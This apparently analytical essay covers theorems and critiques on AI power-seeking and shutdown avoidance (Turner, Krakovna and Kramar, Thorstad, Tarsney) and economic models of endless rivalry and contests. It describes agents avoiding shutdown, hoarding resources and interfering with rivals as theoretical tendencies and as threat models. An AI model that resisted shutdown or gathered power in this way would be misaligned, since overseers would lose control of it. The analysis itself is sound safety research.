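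He thinks short horizons might well help, with some reservations. A very capable agent can do a lot of harm quickly, so a time limit that is safe for one system may not be safe for the next. An agent might also tamper with its clock. People will want agents for long-term jobs such as running factories, companies and scientific experiments. And training on tasks with many steps may produce long-term goals that the developers didn't intend, although he thinks developers may find this easier to check for than most other properties of a goal.

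His argument is about how long the horizon is, which is separate from whether it ends. "Win the championship in 2036" has an endpoint but leaves an agent plenty of time to accumulate resources. An agent with no endpoint and a discount factor of 0.5 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next few rounds.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) rejects the chess robot example altogether. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of options it searches, so a program that searches chess moves cannot decide to rob a bank. This is a good reply to worries about a chess engine, which chooses only between legal moves, but not to worries about an agent that can run software, send messages and spend money, since those actions are already among its options. The agents in Kanchi's release experiment could cancel a rival's jobs because that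 action was among their options too.

### Theorems about power

The chess robot shows how one goal leads to certain drives. In 2021, Turner and four colleagues tried to prove something similar about goals in general, and Turner's thesis includes and extends their results. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by γ. The rewards represent the agent's goal.

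Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the argument in a simplified form. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula leaves out because power concerns the future. E averages over the goals the agent might have. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well under many different goals.

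Turner and his colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for most goals. "Most" here means that if you take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the state with more options as favour the other. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moving towards more options is more often the best action. Being switched off typically leaves an agent in a single state forever, so most goals favour avoiding it.

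Both theorems hold at every discount factor, but the horizon still matters to an agent deciding how much to give up today for a better position. The fraction at the front of the formula is (1 − γ)/γ, the inverse of the γ/(1 − γ) that set the value of the machine, so it cancels the effect of patience on the value of future rewards. An agent that can collect 1 unit in every later round therefore has power 1 whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99, and it has to account for patience separately when making that decision.

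Patience can also affect which action is best. Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk through a hallway to three rooms and stay in whichever it likes best, and each of these five places, including shutdown, has a random reward between 0 and 1 per round. Shutdown is then the best choice with probability 1/2 − γ/4. An extremely impatient agent compares only shutdown with the hallway, so it chooses shutdown half the time. An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses it 27.5% of the time. As γ approaches 1, the probability falls to 25%, because the agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, and shutdown is one of four possibilities.

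Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the discount factor a more direct role. They ask what a trained agent will do in a new situation where it can choose to shut down. Many goals could fit its behaviour in training. For example, an agent that always found a coin at the end of a video game level might have learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals at random.

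Their proof works by swapping rewards:

- Take a goal under which shutting down is best. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so that reward must be larger than the reward for any state the agent could return to often enough.
- Swap the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states. The agent can now collect the large reward repeatedly, so it is better off staying on.
- The agent encountered neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training just as well as the old one.

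If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

A state counts towards n if the agent's visits to it, discounted by how far off they are, add up to more than 1. At a discount factor of 0.5, a state where the agent can stay once it arrives counts only if the agent can reach it in one round. The limit rises to 22 rounds at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99, so a more patient agent has more states worth staying switched on for.

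The result needs several other assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have learned a goal, and the new situation must be so different from training that the agent cannot get back to any state it saw there. Rewards also cannot be negative. This matters for open-ended objectives because they encourage survival only if the agent has something to gain by continuing. If it loses a point for every round it keeps going, a longer horizon gives it more reason to shut down.

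Goals with an endpoint are unusual in these models. A robot rewarded only for winning one game has nothing more to gain once it has won, so shutting down is then exactly as good as anything else. The theorems mostly concern goals under which some states remain better than others, so they are more informative about open-ended objectives than about finite ones.

### What the theorems do not show

Thorstad argues that we can't predict what an agent will do just from what would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Someone who predicts that AI agents will disempower humanity has to show that the agents would want power enough to accept that result. He finds that the theorems don't show this, since avoiding shutdown falls far short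 of taking over. Turner and his colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

He also describes a case where the same reasoning gives an odd result. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so most goals now favour going there. Either developers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much alike and that their number is irrelevant. In the second case, we can't infer much from the number of states outside shutdown either.

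Thorstad's last objection is to counting the goals made by shuffling the values an agent assigns to its options. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffled goals that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. If training teaches an agent reasonable values, the number of bad goals it could have had is weak evidence about its actual goal.

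I think these objections seriously weaken the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking, but they do less harm to the argument about horizons. A person who tells an agent to produce as much as possible has already chosen the goal, so nobody needs to count the alternatives. The agent would gain nothing from Dreamland because it cannot produce anything there, just as a chess robot could not play chess there. Thorstad's bank example still applies. An agent that also cares about the law will pass up a profitable crime, however long its horizon, unless the gain grows large enough to outweigh that concern.

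As evidence that current systems have such concerns, Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not infect people with tumours to speed up the research. This is only mild evidence, because describing a good decision in a chat is easier than making one during a long task. The goal also has an endpoint, so the test does not show how the model would behave with an endless objective.

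Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the claim that agents will seek power, and his argument doesn't need an endless horizon. He models an agent that makes a finite series of choices ending in an outcome, and always picks the option with the best expected result. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually widens the range, because a running agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed.

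A finite objective can therefore give an agent reason to seek power before it finishes. An open-ended objective gives the agent more time to use that power, so more ways of gaining it become worthwhile.

But real options are rarely so easy to compare. Buying computers and hiring chemists each open some possibilities and close others, and unless we know what the agent wants, neither clearly gives it more power. Counting the options doesn't solve this, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. An agent can go up or down, and each path leads to a lottery over three prizes.

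| Choice | Prize A | Prize B | Prize C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down gives the agent a choice of two lotteries, and going up gives it only one. All three lotteries give the same chance of prize C, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers A or B. It goes up if it prefers A, and goes down and takes the second lottery if it prefers B. No agent with a preference between A and B wants the first lottery, so having it available doesn't make such an agent more likely to go down.

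Tarsney finds that the prediction becomes more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have every option available from a weaker position, so the comparison between the two would no longer depend on its goal. Turner similarly finds that a larger share of goals favour seeking power as the amount of power at stake rises. An open-ended objective gives an agent more time to reach such a position and benefit from it, whereas a chess game will usually end first. If an agent is far from having that much power, we can infer that it has reason to look ahead because its objective never ends, but we often can't infer which resources it will go after.

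### How much pressure a lone agent faces

Removing the endpoint has very different effects depending on what extra resources do for the agent. Suppose that the first machine adds half a unit per round, as before, and each further machine adds half as much as the one before it, at the same price of 5. The agent buys no machines at a discount factor of 0.9, four at 0.99 and seven at 0.999, and it never needs more. It buys few machines even though its objective has no endpoint, because the cost of effort limits its demand much as it does in a single contest.

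Now suppose that a machine can use each round either to make one unit or to build another machine. An agent with one machine and ten rounds does best by building for the first eight rounds and then using its 256 machines to make 512 units, compared with 10 units if it never builds. Building for nine rounds gives the same total. Without a deadline, building for one more round always doubles later output, so an agent with a discount factor above 0.5 always prefers to keep building and never makes a unit. In reality it would eventually run short of metal or space, but until then it would only build machines, and the person who asked for as many units as possible would have none.

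Most of the pressure Omohundro describes can therefore exist without any competitor, and it can be strong if resources help the agent get more resources. But a lone agent has no reason to want others to do badly. An agent producing as much as possible gains nothing when a neighbouring factory burns down, unless it can use the land. Omohundro's chess robot would rob a bank for the money, but it would do just as well if it got the same money and the bank lost nothing. An agent rewarded for its lead, like Kanchi's at λ = 1, would do better if the bank were its rival and lost the money.

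This difference can disappear in practice, because resources are limited. If two agents each want to produce as much as possible and both need the same electricity supply, any power one uses is unavailable to the other. Each then has reason to interfere with the other, although neither objective mentions a rival.

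## Endless rivalry when a lead carries over

Two agents that need the same electricity supply will probably compete for it again next month and the month after. Those later months raise the stakes now only if this month's winner starts next month with an advantage, because winning is then worth more than one month's electricity.

In a simple market with two firms, the leader earns 10 each round, the follower earns nothing, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. A single contest, which works like Tullock's raffle, decides who leads first. After that, the lead changes hands with probability s each round, whatever either firm does, and the rounds continue forever. If s = 0, the first winner always leads. If s = 0.5, the first result has no effect on who leads in later rounds.

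The prize in the first contest is the difference between the leader's prospects and the follower's, which we can call D. The leader earns 10 more than the follower this round. Next round the same firm is still ahead with probability 1 − s and behind with probability s, so a share 1 − 2s of its advantage survives. Discounting that share by 0.9 gives D = 10 + 0.9(1 − 2s)D, or

D = 10/(1 − 0.9(1 − 2s))

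The table shows the prize for several values of s. The last column uses a discount factor of 0.99, and the others use 0.9.

| Chance that the lead changes hands each round | One round | Ten rounds | No last round | No last round, more patient firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 34.4 | 35.7 | 48.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 60.6 | 84.7 | 335.6 |
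| 0 | 10 | 65.1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, as they do in a one-round contest. With no last round and a discount factor of 0.9, that comes to 2.5 at s = 0.5, 8.9 at s = 0.1 and 25 at s = 0.

At s = 0.5 the prize is 10 however long the rivalry lasts, so removing the endpoint adds nothing by itself. It adds a lot only when leads last, and then a long finite rivalry comes fairly close to an endless one. A permanent lead is worth 65 over ten rounds and 100 if the rounds never stop. At s = 0.1 the prize is worth 34.4 over ten rounds and only 35.7 if they never stop, because by the eleventh round the first winner is only slightly more likely than its rival to be ahead. Deadlines matter most in the bottom right of the table, where leads last and the firms are patient.

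Carryover also affects when the firms spend. If nothing carried over and they fought a new raffle every round, each would spend 2.5 a round forever, which is worth 25 today. When the first winner leads forever, each firm spends the same 25 all at once. Spending it all at the start is riskier, because a firm has to find the money before it has earned anything, and the loser never gets another chance.

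The analysis so far assumes that the firms care how much they spend. Suppose instead that two agents each have a budget of 100 and an objective that counts only the rounds they spend in the lead. If one contest settles the lead for good, both spend 100 on it. If there is a new contest every round, an agent that spent everything in the first would have nothing left to compete with in later rounds. In equilibrium, each spends 10 in the first round, 9 in the second, 8.1 in the third, and so on. Both still use up their budgets, but much more slowly than in a single contest.

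The rule that endlessness adds nothing without carryover has an exception. Franke and Metzger (2023), in *Repeated Contests with Draws*, study players who compete for one prize and compete for it again whenever a round ends in a draw, which gives neither player an advantage. Their model works like a raffle in which some tickets belong to nobody. With a prize of 10, two players and 2 unowned tickets, each player buys 2 tickets a round, and one round in three is a draw. Each player would buy 2.5 if there were no unowned tickets, but because the players may have to buy tickets several times, their expected combined total is 6 instead of 5. The total is higher with or without a final round, as long as the players choose their effort round by round.

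### What a leader would pay to end the rivalry

So far neither firm has been able to change s, but real leaders can try to lower it, for example by buying the only supplier of a component, tying customers to long contracts or driving the follower out of business. At s = 0.1 the leader's position is worth 67.9 and the follower's is worth 32.1, which add up to 100, the present value of everything the market will ever pay. A permanent lead is worth the full 100, so the leader would pay up to 32.1 to secure one, even though doing so would not raise its earnings this round.

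The price it would pay depends on how many rounds remain.

| Rounds left, counting this one | Value of making the lead permanent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 26.1 |
| No last round | 32.1 |

The same move is worth nothing in the last round, because there is no later round in which the lead could be lost. If there is no last round and the discount factor is 0.99, the move is worth 476.

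Leaders whose position is least secure would pay the most to make their lead permanent. At s = 0.5, a permanent lead is worth 45 more to the leader than its current lead. Firms in such a market spend little on getting ahead, but the leader has a strong reason to change the conditions so that leads last. If both firms expect this, they will also compete harder at the start. Suppose it costs 20 to make a lead permanent. The first leader will pay that and end up with 80, while the follower gets nothing. The prize in the first contest is therefore 80 instead of 10, and each firm spends 20 on it rather than 2.5.

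The follower loses whatever the leader gains by securing its position, so at s = 0.1 it would pay up to 32.1 to prevent this. The leader may also pay the follower to leave the market. If the rivalry costs each firm 1 per round, or 10 in present value, the follower's position is worth 22.1 and the leader's 57.9. Any payment between 22.1 and 42.1 then leaves both firms better off, though it may not benefit their customers.

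*Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2019) builds a similar incentive into a model where two firms climb a ladder of technologies one step at a time. When the firms are level, each earns ½. A firm one step ahead earns 1 and its rival earns nothing. A firm two steps ahead also earns 1, but its lead is permanent. Since the second step adds nothing to the leader's current profit, the leader invests in it only to end the rivalry.

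Liu and colleagues prove that the leader's investment rises by more than the follower's as the interest rate falls. Solving their equations at a rate of 10%, which is close to a discount factor of 0.9, gives an investment of 3.8 for the leader and 2.0 for the follower. At 1% the figures are 38 and 19, and the gap grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Both firms know they would compete hard if they drew level, which gives the leader a reason to pull away and discourages the follower from catching up. Liu and colleagues stress that this result depends on followers having to close the gap gradually. A follower that could jump past the leader would have more to gain.

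### Who tries harder, the leader or the follower

In a market like that, the chance that the lead changes hands depends on how hard each firm tries. Economists have disagreed about which firm tries harder.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) analysed two players racing for a single prize, which goes to whoever reaches the finishing line first. They showed that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage of the race, if at all. They suggested that a monopolist racing for a patent may therefore have little to fear from a potential competitor.

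*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) describes a game in which a small starting lead can end the competition. The first player to reach 16 points wins 20. In each round a player can buy one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8, and if both players buy, each gets an extra point. Players who start level should both buy two points every round. They reach 16 together after six rounds, having spent 4.8 each, and share the prize. If one player starts two points ahead, the follower should give up at once, because the leader would speed up if the gap closed. The leader then buys one point a round and spends 2.8 in total, the same as it would with no rival.

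*A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen 1989) models a contest with a known last round instead of a finishing line. A firm can be ahead, level or behind, more effort makes it more likely to move up, and the benefits are zero-sum. Rasmusen concluded that the leader and the follower try equally hard in the last round, that the leader tries harder in every earlier round, and that both try hardest when they are level.

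A version with raffles shows why. Firms are paid only after the last round, when each gets 10 if it is ahead, 5 if level and nothing if behind. The winner of each raffle moves from behind to level or from level to ahead, and a leader who wins stays ahead.

- In the last round, a leader is fighting to get 10 instead of 5, and a follower is fighting to get 5 instead of 0. Each has 5 at stake and spends 1.25. Level firms are fighting to get 10 instead of 0, so they spend 2.5 each.
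- After subtracting what a firm will spend, entering the last round ahead is worth 6.25, entering it level is worth 2.5 and entering it behind is worth 1.25.
- In the round before, the leader therefore has 3.75 at stake and the follower only 1.25. Rivals in a raffle spend in proportion to their stakes, so the leader spends 0.70 and the follower 0.23. Level firms have 5 at stake and spend 1.25 each.

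The follower has little to gain by drawing level, since that would lead to a last round of heavy spending. The leader avoids that round by staying ahead. It wins three times out of four, so its lead tends to last even though it has no better technology and no stock of tickets. In each of the three rounds before the last round, the leader spends about 1.8 times as much as the follower.

Rasmusen never finished the paper. According to a note in its appendix, the proof for "every earlier round" has a flaw. His argument establishes the result only for the two rounds before the last. The raffle numbers match his claim in every round they cover, but they are only one example.

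*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race with no endpoint, in which two firms keep innovating and their positions depend on how many more innovations one has made than the other. Hörner found that competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to keep its rival from getting out of reach.

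| Model | What ends the rivalry | Who tries hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Vickers | Somebody reaches the finishing line | Often the eventual winner, as if alone |
| Rasmusen | A known last round | Level firms, then the leader |
| Liu and colleagues | Somebody gets two steps ahead | Level firms and the leader, about equally |
| Hörner | Nothing | A firm well ahead, or one that is behind |

Much of the disagreement comes from how far ahead a firm can get. Rasmusen's leader can be only one step ahead, so it can only defend its position, and the follower can always catch up in one step. He argued informally that the conclusion would hold with more steps, since a leader has less to gain as its market share nears 100%. But this leaves out the value of a lead so large that the rival stops trying. In an endless race, such a lead spares the leader intense competition for a very long time, which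 would explain why Hörner's firms keep investing even when they are well ahead.

Another reason is how fast a follower can catch up. Rasmusen noted that if a follower could jump straight into the lead, without first drawing level, the firms would try equally hard whatever the gap between them. Liu and colleagues rely on the same assumption. Whether it holds is an empirical question for each market, and the answer may differ between, say, building power stations and writing software.

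Rasmusen kept a last round partly because firms with an endless future can threaten to punish each other, which makes many patterns of behaviour possible. Hörner let the rivalry continue forever but studied equilibria in which firms respond only to the current gap between them, which rules out threats based on what a rival did earlier.

*The Last Shall Be First* (Arnold, Möller and Roux, 2025) describes situations in which the firm with an initial advantage is not the most likely to succeed in the end. These situations arise more easily when contests are more intense, even though greater intensity also amplifies the leader's advantage.

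In all of the models where followers become discouraged, they do so because their objective penalizes effort. An agent without that penalty would keep fighting while it had any chance left. A leader facing such an agent cannot rely on a large lead to end the fighting, so it gains more from removing its rival.

### Fighting to look unbeatable

A firm can also carry over a reputation. Barbieri and Serena (2025), in *Repeated Contests with Commitment Types*, model a series of auctions in which every bidder pays its bid, the highest bidder wins, and all the bidders know how many rounds there will be. Each bidder has some chance of being an automaton that always bids the full value of the prize. A rational bidder that does the same looks like an automaton, but a single lower bid permanently reveals that it is rational.

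In one example, two bidders compete over three rounds for a prize of 10 per round, and each has a one-in-eight chance of being an automaton. As long as both have bid 10 in every round so far, rational bidders behave as follows.

| Round | Chance that the other bidder is an automaton | Chance that a rational bidder bids 10 | Expected total spending by two rational bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 43% | 11.4 |
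| 2 | 1/4 | 33% | 10 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0% | 5 |

Two rational bidders expect to spend more than the prize in the first round, because they are also competing to be the only one who still looks like an automaton. A bidder who achieves this by the second round can expect a profit of 5 from the rest of the game, since a rival that has shown it is rational will often bid nothing. If both keep bidding 10, each thinks it more likely that the other really is an automaton. By the third round neither would bid 10, both because of this growing suspicion and because a reputation has no value after the last auction.

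Barbieri and Serena find that expected spending over all the rounds equals the total value of the prizes, just as it does when no bidder can be an automaton. The chance to intimidate rivals moves spending to the early rounds, much as a permanent lead did in the raffle.

The automaton resembles an agent told only to win, with a budget equal to the prize. In the dollar auction, a spiteful bidder gained because its rival knew it would keep fighting. Here suspicion is enough, so a company whose agent does care about costs can profit if competitors think it might not. This works only while such agents are fairly rare. With two bidders, once each thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be an automaton, a rational bidder never bids the full amount.

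### What people do when a lead carries over

Kassab and Xie tested their race to 16 points with 94 volunteers, who ran 470 races in total. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. On average, tied players bought about 1.7 points a round, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9. Rasmusen predicted the same ranking, although the race in his model has no finishing line.

However, people were much less willing to give up than the theory implies. A player two or more points behind should buy nothing and the leader should buy one point a round, but both bought more on average, though these averages include rounds with a one-point gap, when buying more can make sense. According to Kassab and Xie, an earlier experiment by Zizzo in 2002 found that leaders did not invest more than followers, so it is uncertain whether leaders invest more.

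Races with no finishing line also tend to produce a lasting leader. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, had volunteers play a research race with several prizes and no fixed end, based partly on Hörner's theory. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether the players keep competing or one takes a lead that the other stops challenging. The volunteers' behaviour depended far less on the rules. In most versions, one player became entrenched and total investment fell.

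*A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), an earlier version of the study, reports this outcome in three of its four experimental conditions, the exception being a control. Investment was highest when the players were close, which goes against the pattern in Hörner's model. People also invested too much on average. Breitmoser and colleagues explain the behaviour by assuming that people usually choose the better option but make mistakes, more often when the options are nearly equally good. If that is right, we may be able to infer less about the exact incentives from how hard people compete than the theories suggest.

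We can't tell from these races what carryover does, because they have no version without it. *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage* (Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon, 2025) compares contests with and without carryover. The experiment paired 80 people, mostly business students, in raffles for a prize of 1,000, with tickets at 1 each. A match was a series of rounds, each with a five in six chance of being followed by another, and everyone played four matches, each against a new opponent. Every round started afresh for half the participants, while in the other half the winner of a round kept 60% of the tickets they had just bought and could use them for free in the next round.

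Without carryover, two players who care only about money and treat each round separately should spend 250 each. Deck and colleagues calculated that with carryover the previous winner should spend 174 and the challenger 277, which lowers the total from 500 to 452. The winner's 174 new tickets and 105 old ones would nearly match the challenger's 277. In theory, then, the previous winner uses its advantage to save money and leaves the odds about even, as at s = 0.5 in the market example.

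The participants did something else. The table gives the average that a pair spent per round, leaving out the opening round of each match.

| | Theory | First two matches | Last two matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing carries over | 500 | 694 | 644 |
| The winner keeps 60% of its tickets | 452 | 957 | 1,038 |

Carryover raised spending by more than a third in the early matches and by about 60% in the later ones. By then, pairs with carryover were spending more than the prize was worth, so they lost money on average. With practice, people without carryover spent a little less, while people with it spent more. People with carryover were also eager to take the lead. In the opening round of the last two matches, before anybody had tickets to carry over, pairs spent about 1,190 with carryover and 630 without.

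Previous winners spent 498 on average, almost the same as challengers' 499, so they did not use their advantage to save money. At those averages, the free tickets would give a previous winner about a 60% chance of winning again.

Deck and colleagues conclude that carryover discourages challengers and provokes previous winners into retaliating. The evidence for discouragement is better. For every 100 extra tickets the previous winner had bought in the last round, the challenger bought about 17 fewer, and no such effect appeared without carryover. But challengers still spent about 50% more than players in the version without carryover, so they had not given up. The evidence for retaliation is weak. For every 100 extra tickets the challenger had bought, the previous winner bought only 4 more, which could be chance, and in the last two matches the estimate was slightly negative.

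The experiment supports the idea that carryover makes an open-ended rivalry more costly. Standard theory predicted almost no difference, so it doesn't explain the extra spending. The sums were small (the average participant left with about $15), and tickets lasted for only one extra round. An AI agent might overspend in the same way if it has picked up human habits, but it might not if it calculates its best reply accurately.

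How carryover works seems to matter too. Deck and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment published by Schmitt and others in 2004, in which both players could carry over some of their spending. There, carryover moved spending into earlier rounds and reduced the total. Deck and colleagues think the results differ because winning gave no special advantage in the earlier experiment. But that experiment also had a fixed number of rounds, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of who kept the tickets from the effect of having no fixed endpoint.

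## Why rivals with no known endpoint may hold back

If nothing carries over between rounds and nobody reacts to what happened in earlier ones, each player spends the same per round in a raffle that never ends as in a single raffle. Rivals who expect to meet again often do react, and this can give each of them a reason to spend less. In theory, that reason disappears if they know which round is the last.

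Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 10 in a new raffle every round. If both spend 2.5, as they would in a single contest, each earns 2.5 a round on average. If neither spends anything, the winner is chosen at random and each earns 5 on average. Both would be better off if neither spent anything, but a player whose rival spends nothing can buy one very cheap ticket and gain almost the whole 10.

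### Counting back from the last round

Suppose the rivals know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the tenth, so each spends 2.5 in it. Both can work this out in advance, so nothing they do in round nine will change what happens in round ten, and they have no reason to hold back in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and the result is the same for ten thousand rounds. Game theorists call this backward induction, and O'Neill used it to solve the dollar auction.

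The argument works only if a single round has just one equilibrium, as the raffle does. If a round had a good equilibrium and a bad one, the players could get each other to hold back early on by threatening to play the bad one at the end. Each player must also be sure that the other will reason all the way back from the last round. In Barbieri and Serena's auctions, doubt about this makes rational bidders fight harder at the start. But if the rival might be someone who holds back until provoked, a rational player has reason not to provoke them until the end is near.

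### The threat to resume fighting

With no known last round, there is nowhere for backward induction to start. Suppose each rival follows a simple rule: spend nothing until somebody spends, and then spend 2.5 in every round from then on. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. At a discount factor of δ, holding back forever is worth 5/(1 − δ) to each player. Cheating brings in almost 10 once and 2.5 in every later round, so holding back is at least as good if

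5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2.5δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 5 ≥ 10 − 7.5δ, which is true when δ is at least 2/3. When δ is 0.9, holding back is worth 50 and cheating 32.5. When δ is 0.5, holding back is worth 10 and cheating 12.5. The size of the prize doesn't change the threshold, because every payoff is proportional to it.

The threat is credible because spending 2.5 is each player's best reply to a rival who spends 2.5, so neither would regret carrying it out.

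A contest doesn't have to be endless for this to work. If players care equally about money now and later but each round has a one-in-three chance of being the last, δ is 2/3 and they expect only three rounds. In theory, this contest can support restraint, while one known to last exactly ten thousand rounds cannot. If the players are also impatient, δ is the chance of another round multiplied by their discount factor, so an 80% chance and a discount factor of 0.9 give 0.72. However, there must be no known limit on the number of rounds. If everyone knows that the contest will stop at random but cannot go past round 100, players have no reason to hold back in that round, and restraint breaks down from there back to the first.

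Rivals too impatient for complete restraint can sustain partial restraint, in which both spend a small amount and return to spending 2.5 if either spends more than that amount. The table shows how patient they need to be.

| Each spends | Each earns per round | Most a cheat can earn in one round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | almost 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.7 | 0.31 |
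| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.10 |

At 0.5, where complete restraint fails, the rivals could still cut their spending from 2.5 to about 0.3.

The punishment can be temporary. At a discount factor of 0.9, the loss from three rounds of fighting outweighs the gain from cheating, and both players can then hold back again. A short punishment is safer when players can misread each other, because under the grim rule one mistake leads to permanent fighting.

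Removing the endpoint makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because spending 2.5 in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. Restraint may also harm people outside the rivalry. Two firms may do no harm if they stop spending on advertising, but if they stop undercutting each other, they are acting as a cartel and their customers pay more.

The calculation also assumes that each raffle starts afresh. If a cheat could win a lasting lead, it might have little to fear from a rival who resumed fighting after falling behind.

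### Rivals with nothing to gain from peace

The threat works because fighting lowers each player's profit by 2.5 a round. It doesn't deter an agent that cares only about the difference between its own profit and its rival's. Between equals, that difference is zero whether both hold back and earn 5 each or both fight and spend 5 each, as relative scorers do in a raffle with a prize of 10. Cheating on a rival that holds back gives the agent a lead of almost 10, and the fight that follows leaves it no worse off than if both had kept holding back. Holding back is therefore not worthwhile at any discount factor below 1.

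More elaborate threats don't help. An agent that spends 5 every round cannot fall behind on average, whatever its rival does, so the worst its rival can threaten is a difference of zero. The agent cannot expect better than zero either, because its rival can protect itself in the same way. Since neither agent can punish or reward the other in later rounds, each round is a separate contest, and each agent spends 5.

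The same is true of two agents that care only about winning. Their chances always add up to 1, so each wins half the time whether both hold back or both spend everything they have.

Kanchi's λ can represent the many objectives that lie between profit and pure comparison. If both rivals weight their objectives by λ, complete restraint requires a discount factor of (2 − λ)/(3 − 2λ).

| Weight on the comparison (λ) | Each spends when fighting | Discount factor needed | Expected number of rounds needed |
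|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 102 |
| 1 | 5 | Impossible | Impossible |

Agents that put a heavy weight on the comparison can still hold back if the future is long enough, because each has some profit to protect. This holds for any λ below 1, but not at λ = 1, where only the comparison matters.

Whether removing the endpoint makes rivals compete less hard therefore depends on what they want. A company that tries to stay ahead because leading is profitable would prefer to earn the same money with less effort. An agent instructed to pursue the lead for its own sake would keep competing as hard as before, even if it understood exactly how many resources the rivalry was consuming.

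### What people do in the raffle

*Indefinitely Repeated Contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2018) tested the theory on 240 people at Chapman University. Pairs competed for a prize of 120, and each player could spend any whole number from 0 to 120. In a single round, the equilibrium is for each player to spend 30 and earn 30 on average, whereas each would earn 60 on average if both spent nothing. Because a player who cheats must spend at least 1, the threshold for complete restraint is 0.663, slightly below 2/3.

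Everyone played ten matches, each against a new opponent. In some sessions, the computer decided at random after each round whether the match would continue, with a chance of either 50% or 80%. Those matches lasted an average of two or five rounds, respectively. In other sessions, players knew that every match had exactly two rounds or exactly five. In half of the sessions, one player won the whole prize. In the rest, the two players divided it in proportion to their spending, as firms might divide a market.

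The researchers focused on the first round of each match because it is the only round in which players in the random and fixed versions expect the same number of rounds.

| | Exactly 2 rounds | Random, 2 on average | Exactly 5 rounds | Random, 5 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 39 | 43 | 31 | 32 |
| Shared prize | 49 | 52 | 34 | 40 |

In theory, complete restraint was possible only in the random matches that averaged five rounds, but people in those matches still spent more than 30. In all four comparisons, people spent more in random matches than in fixed ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though most of the differences are small enough to be chance. After Brookins and colleagues controlled for the players' gender and attitude to risk, long-run spending was significantly higher in some of the random matches.

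Some players who competed for the whole prize chose exactly 20. That would be sensible partial restraint, since two players who spend 20 each earn 40 instead of 30, and it requires a discount factor of only about 0.17. But people also chose 20 in matches with a known end, so they may have just picked a convenient round number.

The published version of the study, *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021), reaches a different conclusion. It reports that people spent less when they expected longer matches, although the effect weakened with experience, and that they spent less in matches of random length than in matches of fixed length.

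The two versions differ less on match length than they seem to. In the 2018 data, people in the longer random matches spent about 11 less in first rounds than people in the shorter ones. In the winner-takes-all version, the gap was about 12 at the start and had vanished by the eighteenth round. Whether to call this weak support for the theory or support that fades with practice is partly a matter of emphasis.

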